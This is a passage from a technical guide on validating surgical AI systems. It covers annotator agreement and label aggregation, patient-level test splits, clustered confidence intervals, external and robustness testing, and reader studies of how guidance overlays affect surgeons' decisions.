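How much experience annotators need depends on the task. In *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, eight people outlined kidneys in 454 images. The two senior surgeons had Dice scores above 0.8 on 73% and 72% of their outlines, compared with 84% and 77% for two junior urologists, about 77% for each of two engineers, and 72% and 70% for two people with no urological experience. A kidney is large and easy to recognise, so patience in tracing it may matter more than surgical knowledge. Telling the cystic duct from the common bile duct depends more on surgical knowledge. A sensible arrangement is for experienced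 surgeons to name the structures and trained annotators to trace them.

### Labelling independently

Annotators should work without seeing each other's labels or the model's output. They also shouldn't know whether the patient was injured, because a mistake looks more obvious to someone who knows how the operation ended.

The SAGES CVS Challenge, an international competition for software that assesses the critical view, followed much of this procedure. According to *MOSaiC* (2023), a paper on the annotation platform, annotators had to reach a minimum standard in an "annotation school" and then labelled videos without seeing each other's answers. The challenge's 1,000 videos came from 54 institutions in 24 countries, and three surgeons from a pool of 20 rated each video.

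Labeling everything several times is slow. Outlining the rectal vessels took 60 to 90 seconds per image, and sometimes more than two minutes. A faster approach is to have one person label everything and several others relabel a random sample. For the *Heidelberg colorectal data set for surgical data science*, researchers picked ten random moments from each of 30 operations, and five surgeons independently named the phase of the operation at each one. One of the five had made the original labels, so the team could also measure how well that surgeon's new labels matched the original ones.

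Once the independent labels are stored, a senior surgeon or a panel can review the disagreements, a step called adjudication. Some will be slips, such as a missed frame, which the reviewer can correct. Others will be real differences of opinion, which the final dataset should preserve by recording each annotator's original label, a code identifying the annotator, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it.

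Removing videos that annotators disagree on makes a dataset look cleaner than the surgery it represents. In *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, two surgeons labelled each video. The team removed 77 of 448 videos from its main dataset because the surgeons agreed on less than 80% of frames, and analysed those videos separately. If a developer discards such videos without analysing them, the reported accuracy will probably be too high, because videos that confuse two surgeons are likely to confuse a model as well.

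### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of clips that two annotators label the same way, but they would agree on some clips by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two surgeons each judge 100 clips and each decides that 30 show the critical view.

| | Surgeon B: achieved | Surgeon B: not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A: achieved | 20 | 10 | 30 |
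| Surgeon A: not achieved | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 clips. If each had picked 30 clips at random, they would both have said "achieved" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of clips and "not achieved" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance alone would give 58% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators.

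Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If the two surgeons had each said "achieved" for only 10 clips and still agreed on 80, they would never have both said "achieved" for the same clip, and kappa would be −0.11. Kappa can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *Virtual reality volumetric rendering versus cross-sectional imaging for pancreatic cancer resectability assessment*, ten participants agreed 96.7% of the time on whether a tumour touched one artery, but kappa was −0.017. Researchers should therefore publish the counts and the raw agreement alongside kappa, although many papers report no agreement figure.

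Raw agreement can also make labels look more reliable than they are. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared surgeons' written reports and AI software with the majority view of three experts on 279 gallbladder videos. Each matched the experts in 206 cases, but kappa was 0.13 for the reports and 0.45 for the software. The reports' kappa was lower because they recorded the critical view as achieved in 258 cases, almost regardless of what the video showed, which also makes them a poor source of labels.

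Papers describe these numbers in different words. On a widely used scale, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". Grüter and colleagues used a different measure of agreement and called values in that range "fair", which means 0.21 to 0.40 on the kappa scale.

### How far surgeons disagree about the critical view

The three experts in the study by Dayan and colleagues were unanimous on 75% of the videos, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.58. Each expert also rated every video a second time. Kappa was between 0.83 and 0.92 for an expert's two sets of ratings, and between 0.48 and 0.64 for pairs of experts. Each expert evidently applied a fairly steady standard, but the standards differed, so having one surgeon label everything twice would have made the labels look much more certain than they were.

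Agreement between raters was similar in the SAGES challenge, which used videos from a wider range of hospitals. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) reports how many of the three raters judged that each of 700 training videos met all three criteria. No raters did for 360 videos, one did for 146, two did for 90 and all three did for 104. The raters split on 236 videos, or 34%, and the counts imply a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.47. They split on only 26% of the 300 test videos, but kappa was again about 0.47 because fewer of those videos passed, which made chance agreement higher.

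Annotators seem to have the most trouble with clearance of the hepatocystic triangle. Grüter and colleagues had 19 surgeons and 31 trainees score 283 videos, with one surgeon and one trainee scoring each video. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between videos.

| Criterion | Published ICC, for the average of two raters | Implied ICC for one rater |
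|---|---|---|
| Triangle cleared | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Cystic plate exposed | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Two structures enter the gallbladder | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The last column matters more for a dataset with one annotator per video, because averaging two scores removes some of the noise. The triangle may be hardest because surgeons have to decide how much remaining fat is too much. Dayan and colleagues also report their lowest kappa, 0.29, for the triangle, but they don't make clear whether it compares the experts with each other or with the software.

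These differences affect whether a video passes. With a pass mark of 5 out of 6 points, the surgeon and the trainee reached different results on 82 of the 283 videos (29%), and the trainee was stricter in 52 of those. No video was scored by two surgeons, so the study can't show whether surgeons agree with each other more than they agree with trainees. It therefore can't establish Grüter and colleagues' conclusion that trainees assess the view as well as surgeons do. The raters also had no training in the scoring system, which may have lowered agreement.

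### Agreement on outlines

Researchers can calculate the IoU between two annotators' outlines in the same way as between a model's outline and a reference. Images in which only one annotator marked a duct need separate treatment, because counting them as an IoU of zero mixes disagreement about whether the duct is visible with disagreement about where its edge lies.

Cosma and colleagues discuss a model that marks the cystic duct and cystic artery with an IoU of 65%, compared with 70% between human annotators. This is close to human level only in the sense that, on average, the model's outlines overlapped the reference almost as much as one person's outlines overlapped another's. The gap could be trivial, because on a duct 3 mm wide, a sideways shift of about 0.5 mm gives an IoU of 70% and a shift of about 0.6 mm gives 65%.

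It could also be serious if two people find every duct and differ slightly about its edges, while a model traces most ducts well and misses the rest. The earlier paper on this model, by Owen and colleagues, gives some reason for concern. The best version of the model also had an IoU of 0.65, but it found only 75% of the ducts and arteries when an outline needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count. The paper doesn't report this figure for people, who may also fall short of 0.5 on some thin structures.

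In the earlier paper, surgical data annotators drew the outlines under the supervision of an anatomy specialist, using guidelines that surgeons had checked, so here too "human level" would not mean "as good as a surgeon". The team merged the duct and the artery into one class, so a model could confuse them without lowering its score. The scoring also ignored a 10-pixel margin around each structure, which raises scores, so a fair comparison would have to ignore the same margin when measuring agreement between annotators.

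One of the three surgeons who reviewed the outputs also noticed that the model had marked the common bile duct in one image. This error counts in the IoU only as a patch of wrong pixels, but during an operation the guidance would be highlighting the main duct as one of the structures to cut.

### Approval after seeing the output

*Development of an artificial intelligence system using deep learning* (Tokuyasu, Iwashita and colleagues, 2020) describes the early landmark detector that two surgeons approved in 22 of 23 test videos. They approved it despite its low average precision, which ranged across the four landmarks from 0.074 for the cystic duct to 0.320 for the common bile duct.

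Average precision compares the detector's boxes with the labels image by image, so a box that is too large or slightly to one side can count as wrong. The surgeons instead watched each short video and decided together whether it gave the information needed to prevent a bile duct injury, so a box that was roughly right for part of the time could pass. They approved five of the six videos in which they judged that the detector had failed to find the cystic duct.

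Problems with the labels may explain some of the low score. The same two surgeons had made them, and the team judged their initial agreement to be poor but didn't publish a measurement. The surgeons then reviewed the videos together to settle the labels. The test was also easier than ordinary practice because the team had excluded 131 of its 230 videos for scarring, bleeding or hard-to-see landmarks.

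Approval of this kind is weaker evidence than blinded labels because the output influences the judgement. A surgeon shown a box around a strip of tissue only has to decide whether it looks reasonable, whereas a surgeon labelling the bare image has to find the duct, and might choose a different strip or decide that no duct is visible. Surgeons can also easily overlook a structure that the model failed to mark, because nothing on the screen points to it. The test of the common bile duct detector by Yin and colleagues had a similar weakness, since surgeons checked the model's existing results. Live studies also have this weakness when the surgeon sees the software's assessment of the critical view before giving their own.

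Surgeons' opinions of the output are still useful for judging whether an error would matter in practice. Researchers could make these opinions more informative by mixing the model's outlines with another surgeon's, and with some deliberately placed on the wrong structure, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers approve many of the misplaced outlines, their approval of the model's outlines means little. Owen and colleagues did part of this by having three surgeons rank the outputs of three models without knowing which model produced which output. The ranking partly reflected taste, however, as in the comment "I like narrow overlays not zones".

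### Combining several annotators' labels

Most tests need a single reference, so the team has to combine the annotators' labels. In a consensus, the annotators discuss each case until they agree. Discussion can bring out a detail that one of them missed, but a senior or confident colleague may also sway the others, and the final label doesn't show whether anyone objected.

A majority vote keeps the judgements independent but treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous decision. The result also depends on whether raters vote on each criterion or on the whole view. The SAGES challenge takes a majority on each criterion separately. Suppose one rater accepts all three criteria, another accepts only the first two, and the last accepts only the third. Each criterion then has two votes, so the video passes, although only one rater thought the view was complete. This happened in 11 of the 700 training videos.

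With a small panel, the result also depends partly on which annotators are chosen. If 8 of the 20 surgeons in the pool would pass a video and 12 would fail it, a random panel of three would still pass it about a third of the time. *Surgical data science*, a consensus paper on the field, cites research on CT scans that concluded that a reference standard might need more than three annotators.

Xiang and colleagues show how majority labels can hide risk. Of the 495 training videos that failed by majority, 135 had one rater who would have passed them. The researchers built a system that confirms the critical view before the surgeon applies the first clip, and set its threshold so that it should wrongly confirm about 10% of failed videos on average. In the test set, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 failed videos that one rater would have passed, or 21%. A stricter threshold reduced that to two,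 but the share of adequate videos that the system confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%. Although 39 videos is a small sample, the pattern makes sense, because videos that one expert would pass tend to resemble those that two would pass.

Probabilistic labels keep more of this information. If two of three raters accept a criterion, the label is 0.67 instead of "yes", and Xiang and colleagues trained their model on such fractions. The fraction is the share of raters who accepted the criterion, not the chance that they were right. It may also reflect one person's habits. In another public dataset, Endoscapes2023, the same annotator was the only one to accept 18 of the 20 disputed cases. Researchers can detect this only if the dataset records who gave each label, and the SAGES challenge doesn't release that information.

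Owen and colleagues softened their labels differently, assigning full confidence at the centre of a structure and less towards and beyond its edge. This raised the model's IoU on the test images from 0.50 to 0.62. But the confidence faded according to a fixed formula, so the labels don't show where annotators disagreed.

The best way to combine annotators' labels depends on what the labels are for. For the hypothetical overlay that outlines hazardous tissue, developers could count an area as hazardous if any annotator marked it, because missing a duct is worse than giving a needless warning. They would have to fix the number of annotators in advance, since adding annotators can enlarge the hazardous area but never shrink it. For the critical view, they could use the majority label as the main reference and report the error rate on disputed videos separately.

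### What annotators cannot settle

Annotators can all agree on a label that is wrong. The illusion that leads one surgeon to mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct can mislead several annotators who watch the same video. If tissue covers a duct completely, adding more annotators won't reveal where it runs, so questions like this need a different kind of evidence. The protocol should let annotators answer "can't tell", and developers shouldn't convert that answer to "no duct".

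| Question | Better reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a duct run under thin tissue? | Fluorescent dye | The light penetrates only a short distance |
| Which duct is this? | X-ray of the bile ducts | Someone has to match the X-ray to the video, and surgeons can misread it |
| Is this tissue cancerous? | Pathology | The sample has to be traced back to its place in the image |
| Was the patient injured? | Follow-up after the operation | It can't show which frame or label was wrong |

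Dye is the most practical option for ducts, because the team can film the same view in ordinary and near-infrared light and use one image to label the other. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* describes a Korean group that used dye to highlight the bile ducts in 30 videos of operations on living liver donors. The resulting model had a Dice score of 0.73 for the ducts but only 0.43 for the place to cut. Surgeons still have to judge where to cut, because the dye only shows where the duct is.

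Pathology matters most when appearance is a poor guide to the diagnosis. In *Interobserver Agreement for Single Operator Choledochoscopy Imaging*, nine observers watched 27 videos from a tiny camera inside the bile ducts, 11 of which showed cancers. Their agreement on the final diagnosis was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08). A majority vote would still give every video a label, but a model trained on those labels would learn very little about cancer.

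Patient follow-up measures the outcome that patients care about and reveals injuries that the surgeon didn't notice at the time. Xiang and colleagues say that no dataset for the critical view records bile duct injuries. A dataset that did would include only about two to four major injuries per 1,000 ordinary operations. An uneventful recovery also can't serve as a label for "critical view achieved", because most patients are unharmed even when the surgeon doesn't achieve the full view.

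## Testing accuracy on recorded operations

Once the reference labels are ready, developers can test the system on recorded operations. These tests put no patient at risk, and developers can repeat them whenever the model changes. But the scores can easily be too optimistic, usually because the test recordings resemble the training recordings too closely or leave out difficult operations. The following order of work guards against both problems:

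1. Assign each patient's recordings to training, tuning or testing before training starts.
2. Fix the model, its thresholds and the method of calculating the results.
3. Run the fixed system on operations from hospitals that supplied no training data (external validation).
4. Include every eligible operation from a set period, and add extra difficult cases as a separate group.
5. Report results for each structure and operating condition, with confidence intervals that reflect the number of patients.

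### How published tests fall short

Reinke and colleagues spent three years cataloguing the mistakes researchers make when they test surgical AI. After a survey and a workshop, they ran six rounds of a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires individually and then respond to feedback from the group. The panel grew from 60 to 92 experts, about a third of whom had clinical expertise. It settled on 18 common pitfalls in data, metric selection and reporting, along with 124 recommendations. Between 46% and 70% of the panel took part in each round.

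The team reviewed 46 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a leading meeting on medical image analysis, to find out how common the pitfalls are. The median test set had 22 videos, and the smallest had two. In 66% of the papers, it was unclear how the researchers combined their results into one score. Only one paper gave confidence intervals, and 98% didn't report how much annotators disagreed.

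A second review, of 89 papers from the 2025 conference, found no general improvement. The share of papers that did not make clear whether the researchers had kept a test set untouched rose from 37% to 74%. Part of that rise may come from a change in method. Two people had read each of the 2023 papers, while one person did the second review with a simpler protocol. Conference papers tend to present new techniques, so these figures don't describe the evidence manufacturers give regulators.

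### Splitting the recordings by patient

Frames from one operation share a patient, a surgeon and a camera. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, a model can score well by recognising an operation from its training data. Reinke and colleagues showed this with a model that outlines instruments. When they split the frames at random, the model had a Dice score of 0.74 on its test set but only 0.55 on new data.

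The test of the model that scored an IoU of 0.96 but failed on another hospital's images had the same flaw. *Real-time robust liver and gallbladder segmentation during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Ghobadi, Ismail and colleagues, 2024) used CholecSeg8k, a public dataset of 8,080 labelled images from 17 operations. The researchers picked 4,040 images at random, then randomly assigned 2,828 to training, 808 to tuning and 404 to testing. On average, each operation supplied about 166 training images and 24 test images. For a typical test image, the chance that at least one of its four nearest neighbours in the dataset was in the training set was 82%.

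The best model's mean IoU for the liver and gallbladder was 0.959. The team couldn't calculate a score for the images from the other hospital, in Malaysia, because it had no labels for them, but the model visibly missed large areas of the organs and sometimes confused blood with liver. The team also attributed errors to bright reflections and to detail lost when the images were resized. The paper includes only one of these images, which shows that the model can fail at another hospital but not how often.

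The same paper compares its score of 0.959 with an average IoU of 0.79 for the liver and gallbladder in an earlier study, whose images came from 136 institutions. The comparison can't show which model is better, because the earlier model was tested on a much more varied set of images.

*AMAY-Net* uses the same public dataset but avoids this problem by assigning all the images from an operation to one subset. But with only 17 operations, a 20% test set would contain three or four patients.

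Developers also need to look for hidden overlap between datasets. CholecSeg8k comes from a larger public collection, Cholec80, so a model trained on all of Cholec80 has been trained on every operation in CholecSeg8k. A single hospital's files can also contain duplicates, and one team found a duplicate recording among its London test videos.

### Fixing the system before the final test

Developers use the tuning set to choose between models and set thresholds, and should use the test set only once, at the end. If they choose a model by its test score, that score is partly luck. Ghobadi and colleagues trained models with 100 combinations of four network designs and 25 image-processing components, and ranked the best three by their test scores. Those three scores differed by less than 0.001.

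Suppose 100 models are equally good and chance moves each test score up or down by about 0.02. If the chance errors were independent, the top score would be about 0.05 too high on average. The effect is smaller when all the models are tested on the same images, because they then share much of the chance error.

The method of averaging can also determine which model looks best. Reinke and colleagues ranked ten instrument-outlining algorithms from a past competition in six ways, for example by pooling all frames, or by scoring each video or each phase of the operation first. Four of the five alternatives to the competition's method produced a different winner. A developer who chooses the method after seeing the results can therefore influence which model ranks first.

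Cosma and colleagues advise researchers to keep the same model and decision threshold for external validation at other hospitals, and to report any operations in which the recording or the software failed. A hospital that adjusts the threshold to suit its own cases needs a new set of cases to test the adjusted system.

### Thousands of frames from ten patients

Results on frames from the same operation tend to be right or wrong together, so a test on thousands of frames is less precise than it looks. Reinke and colleagues measured the effect using 2,231 frames from ten bowel operations. They first calculated confidence intervals as if every frame were independent, by drawing frames at random from the whole set, recalculating the score and repeating this 1,000 times. They then used a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws videos at random and then frames within them. This made the intervals 2.3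 times as wide for the Dice score and 2.1 times as wide for a measure of boundary accuracy.

The difference was larger for a model that recognises surgical actions, which the team tested on 45 gallbladder operations. The interval was 7.2 times as wide for one measure of accuracy and 13.3 times as wide for mean average precision.

A standard formula explains most of the effect. If a test set has *N* frames, with *m* from each video, and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same video, then:

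equivalent number of independent frames = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

For 2,000 frames from ten videos, *m* is 200. With a correlation of 0.1:

2,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 2,000 / 20.9 ≈ 96

The test set therefore carries about as much information as 96 independent frames, and the correct confidence interval is about 4.6 (√20.9) times as wide as one that treats all frames as independent. Labelling more frames from the same patients would barely narrow the correct interval.

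| Videos | Frames per video | Total frames | Equivalent independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 408 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 |

By this formula, the 2.3-fold widening for instruments corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.02. Correlation alone can't account for the 13.3-fold widening, because with about 88 frames per video it could widen the interval for a simple average by a factor of 9.4 at most. The rest probably comes from the metric, which averages across 100 types of action, many of them absent from any one video.

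The figure of 96 describes only the precision of the average score. Extra frames do not add patients to the test. If one patient in 20 has anatomy that confuses the model, a test on ten patients has a 60% chance of including nobody with that anatomy. Ten patients from one hospital also give no information about differences between hospitals. For a safety requirement, the simplest solution is to count operations instead of frames, as the illustrative requirement sheet does for missed hazards.

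### GoNoGoNet on operations from elsewhere

GoNoGoNet, the model that marks safe and hazardous zones, is one of the few with both internal and external results. *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance* (Madani, Namazi and colleagues, 2020) describes its development on 2,627 frames from 290 videos, supplied by 153 surgeons in 37 countries. Four experienced surgeons drew the reference zones. The team used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine.

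*Validation of an artificial intelligence platform* (Laplante, Namazi and colleagues, 2023) reports the external test, which used 47 frames from 25 new videos by nine surgeons in three countries. Six experts drew the zones, and the test compared GoNoGoNet's output with the area on which they agreed. The F1 score in the table is the same as the Dice score.

| Measure | Safe zone, internal | Safe zone, external | Hazardous zone, internal | Hazardous zone, external |
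|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The external sensitivity, specificity and accuracy together imply that the safe zone covered about 11% of the picture. A program that never marked anything as safe would have had an accuracy of about 89%, slightly below GoNoGoNet's 92%.

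The model missed about half of the safe zone, which may only make a surgeon more cautious. Its precision for the safe zone, 0.70, is more worrying because it means that about 30% of the area the model marked as safe lay outside the zone the experts had agreed on.

The fall in the safe-zone F1 score is probably real. If each of the 25 videos counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the external score runs from about 0.49 to 0.67, which excludes the internal score of 0.70. The small fall for the hazardous zone could easily be due to chance. But the external test used different experts as well as different operations, so unfamiliar images may not explain the whole difference.

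Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, ran GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations with bile duct injuries and 11 operations on inflamed gallbladders that experts had judged safe. The share of instrument contacts outside the model's safe zone was about 34 percentage points higher in the injury group. With the strictest threshold for marking tissue as safe, four of the 11 contacts that caused the injuries were in the hazardous zone, two were in the safe zone and five were in neither.

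Nobody saw the zones during these operations, so the study can't show whether seeing them would have changed what the surgeons did. A warning limited to the hazardous zone would have covered four of the 11 injuries (36%, 95% CI 11% to 69%). A warning for any contact outside the safe zone would have covered nine, but surgeons also touch tissue there in uneventful operations, so it might sound too often to be useful.

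The groups may differ because the surgeons in the injury group dissected less carefully. Distorted anatomy may also have led the model to mark a smaller safe zone, which would put more contacts outside it however careful the surgeon was. The published 99% confidence interval for the difference, 31 to 36 percentage points, is implausibly narrow for 22 patients, probably because it treats every contact as independent. A randomised trial that shows GoNoGoNet's output during live operations was planned to start in September 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*.

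### What happens at other hospitals

External tests are still rare. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (2026), a review of 113 studies in general surgery, found external or multicentre validation in only 13. Cosma and colleagues found that 24 of 39 gallbladder studies had not gone beyond early experiments or internal tests. Several of the other 15 came from the same few research groups, so they are not independent of one another.

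*Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) shows clearly how a change of hospital can affect a model's accuracy. The researchers trained the same type of model separately in London, Milan and Beijing to name the current step of a robotic prostate removal, then ran the Milan and Beijing models on nine London recordings.

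| Model trained in | Accuracy on its own hospital's recordings (95% interval) | Accuracy on London recordings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| London | 93% (89–96%) | Same test |
| Milan | 87% (84–90%) | 72% (64–79%) |
| Beijing | 89% (78–96%) | 63% (56–69%) |

The team calculated these intervals by resampling whole recordings, which makes them suitably wide. In London, the Milan model led the Beijing model by 9.6 percentage points, but the interval for the difference just includes zero, so nine recordings are too few to show which model is better there.

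Accuracy varied widely between steps, which the overall scores don't show. The Beijing model identified 97% of the frames in which London surgeons were freeing the bladder, compared with 55% for the Milan model. For dissection behind the bladder neck, the Beijing model identified 13% and the Milan model 49%. The 97% figure overstates how well the Beijing model recognised bladder-freeing, because the model also gave that label to 73% of the frames from another step, in which surgeons cut through the front of the bladder neck.

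Different surgical habits probably explain part of the drop. All 39 London recordings followed the same order of steps, while surgeons in Milan dissected behind the bladder neck before freeing the bladder in all 40 of theirs. The hospitals also used slightly different lists of steps, and the team counted any label missing from London's list as an error. An overlay that outlines organs may depend less on the order of the operation, but it still has to work with unfamiliar cameras and techniques.

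For other tasks, accuracy drops in some external tests but not in others. EndoDigest produced usable clips in 91% of cases in an internal test and 75% at four hospitals. A model for donor liver surgery, developed with 48 videos from three institutions, had an external Dice score of about 0.65 for vessels and the plane to dissect, according to *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation*. The model in *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* performed about as well externally as internally, though it recognised organs less well than instruments.

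More varied training data may help. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a model trained on many types of operation. Without further training, it matched the Dice score of a model trained specifically on CholecSeg8k, a dataset of gallbladder removals. This result is encouraging, but gallbladder removal was also the best-represented operation in the ATLAS model's training data. The videos came with little information about hospitals or equipment, so it is hard to judge how unfamiliar the test images were. Most clips lasted less than 30 seconds, and the researchers didn't assess whether the outlines were accurate enough to help a surgeon.

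Privacy rules can limit which models researchers compare. *Surg-R1* (2026) includes external tests on gallbladder operations from four hospitals, three in China and one in France. The team couldn't upload the recordings to commercial cloud services, so it compared only models that could run on local computers.

### Smoke, blood, inflammation and scarring

Poor visibility lowers accuracy, but an average over all frames can hide the effect. Reinke and colleagues compared seven algorithms that outline each instrument separately. In frames where instruments crossed, the typical algorithm's median Dice score was 0.34 lower than its median for all frames, and one algorithm's was 0.52 lower. Smoke and motion caused smaller but clear drops. Only 260 of the 2,231 frames showed crossing instruments, so the overall score barely reflected the problem. The experiment tested instruments, and the drop may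 differ in size for anatomy.

Researchers often test robustness by degrading clean images. *LapaFM* (2026) added artificial smoke to surgical images and then used its model to remove it. Dice scores for instruments in the cleaned images were 0.935 and 0.941 on two datasets, not significantly different from those in the smoke-free images. Polyp (bowel-lining growth) classification recovered only partly, probably because the cleaned images had lost fine detail. Smoke removal may also work less well for ducts than for instruments, which have strong, simple outlines. Real smoke also moves and thickens, and can hide a structure completely.

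*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses a stricter test for software that detects when a segmentation model has failed. The researchers degraded images in six ways, including blur, noise, compression and changes in brightness, each at five levels of severity. In one part of the study, they trained the failure detector on five kinds of degradation and tested it on the sixth. This is sensible because developers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong with an image. But the 24,750 degraded test frames are versions of just 825 originals from three recorded sequences, so they are far less varied than one might expect from such a large set.

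Inflammation and scarring are harder to simulate because they change the anatomy itself. Cosma and colleagues found only two studies of gallbladder surgery that directly addressed scarring or bleeding. In the first, a model trained on 21 operations for acute inflammation outlined scar tissue with a Dice score of 0.61. Outside experts rated its output 3.98 out of 5 on average for 20 operations from other hospitals, but experts' approval of output they are shown is weak evidence of its accuracy.

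In the second study, software generated a version of each image without blood before the model checked it for scar tissue. This improved the model's agreement with each of three experts, but the test covered only 99 images from 20 patients. The method is also risky because the tissue that the software draws in place of blood may not match the tissue underneath.

Developers therefore need recordings of real difficult operations. Testing on consecutive patients gives a realistic mix, but few of the operations will be difficult. Developers can add more difficult ones, but the overall failure rate then depends on how many they add. Suppose a model fails in 2% of easy operations and 20% of difficult ones. Its overall failure rate is 2% if the test includes no difficult operations, 3.8% if they make up a tenth of it, and 11% if they make up half. If developers report the two groups separately,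 each hospital can estimate the failure rate for its own mix of patients.

The training data need difficult images too. Reinke and colleagues found that algorithms trained without poor-quality frames did considerably worse on difficult ones. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes a dataset that is a better example to follow. It contains 371 videos from five hospitals, covers a range of difficulty, and has labels for adverse events as well as the steps of the operation.

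### Reporting each structure separately

The smallest structures often have the lowest scores. In *RobustSurg* (2025), a standard segmentation model labelled 97.8% of pixels correctly and had a mean IoU of 0.88, but its IoU was 0.95 for the liver, 0.75 for the cystic duct and 0.56 for the hepatic vein. Another method had a lower mean IoU, 0.86, but scored 0.69 for the hepatic vein. A developer choosing by mean IoU would have rejected the second method, even though it was better at finding a major blood vessel.

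Scores for rare structures may rest on very few patients. Several structures in *ATLAS*, for example, appear in only a few test clips. Developers should therefore state how many patients each structure appeared in, and avoid claiming that the system recognises a structure that appeared in only two or three.

Each score also needs a simple baseline for comparison. Only 4.33% of the 431 videos that SurgSmart checked for the critical view showed it completely, so a program that always answered "not achieved" would have been right about 96% of the time. Reinke and colleagues give a similar example, in which three general-purpose AI models had to find when an event happened in a short surgical video. The models came within five seconds of the right time in 43%, 36% and 28% of cases, while a model that received only the text of the question did so in 21% of cases.

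## Testing how the display affects the surgeon's attention and decisions

A model can score well on recorded operations and still not help the surgeon. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Surgeons may likewise ignore a correct overlay, follow a wrong one, or focus on the overlay so closely that they miss something beside it. Developers therefore need to test the surgeon and the display together, which they can do on recorded video or a simulator without risk to patients.

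### Designing the test

In the simplest test, surgeons watch short clips that stop just before a decision, such as where to make the first cut, and mark their answer on the last frame. The researchers need answers to the same clips with and without guidance. A surgeon who sees a clip twice may remember it, so half the surgeons can see the odd-numbered clips with guidance and the even-numbered ones without it, and the other half can do the reverse. The order of the clips should be random, because if the guided ones always come last, improvement from practice will look like a benefit of the guidance.

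Some of the guidance should be deliberately wrong, because a good model makes too few errors in a small test to show how surgeons respond to them. The test for the invented gallbladder overlay might have five conditions.

| What the screen shows | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| No overlay | How often surgeons choose safely unaided |
| A correct outline | How much the guidance helps |
| No outline over the main bile duct | Whether surgeons take unmarked tissue to be clear |
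| The outline on the wrong structure | Whether surgeons follow it |
| A "no guidance" notice | Whether surgeons go back to their usual checks |

Researchers should report these conditions separately, because an average can hide new errors. Suppose surgeons choose safely in 80% of clips unaided, 92% with a correct outline and 40% with a wrong one. If the outline is right 95% of the time, unsafe choices fall from 200 to 106 per 1,000 decisions. But in the 50 decisions with a wrong outline, they rise from 10 to 30. With these figures, showing the outline helps on average only if it is right more than 77% of the time, and that threshold rises if the new errors are more harmful than the old ones.

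The share of wrong outlines also affects the result. If half are wrong, surgeons will soon distrust them all, and the test will understate how often they follow errors from a system they trust. One wrong outline in ten, copied from the model's real mistakes, is a reasonable compromise. Twenty surgeons who each see 40 guided clips would then give 80 responses to wrong guidance, although responses from the same surgeon or about the same clip aren't independent.

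Researchers can record the surgeon's decision, how long it took, where the surgeon looked, and how demanding the task felt. Gaze is easy to misinterpret. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth, and 20 radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Researchers therefore have to ask surgeons what they saw as well as track where they looked.

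Recovery from error is harder to test with clips that stop at the decision. On a simulator, the surgeon can start to act on a wrong outline, and researchers can time how long the surgeon takes to notice the mistake and change course. They can also check whether the surgeon ignores the next few correct outlines.

### Two experiments with gallbladder overlays

Sonoda and colleagues, at Keio University in Tokyo, tested an overlay that marks an "alert zone" around the main bile duct. They recruited ten trainees in their fifth or sixth year after qualifying, who had typically done 60 to 80 gallbladder removals, and randomly split them into two groups. Each group watched ten-second clips from ten operations, first five without the overlay and then the other five with it. The five operations that one group saw with the overlay, the other group saw without it.

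The trainees correctly judged whether a proposed first cut was safe in 58% of answers without the overlay (29 of 50) and 90% with it (45 of 50). In a second exercise, on the contour of the gallbladder's surface, correct answers rose from 70% to 92%. The paper's discussion gives different figures without explanation (64% and 90% for the alert zone, 62% and 88% for the surface).

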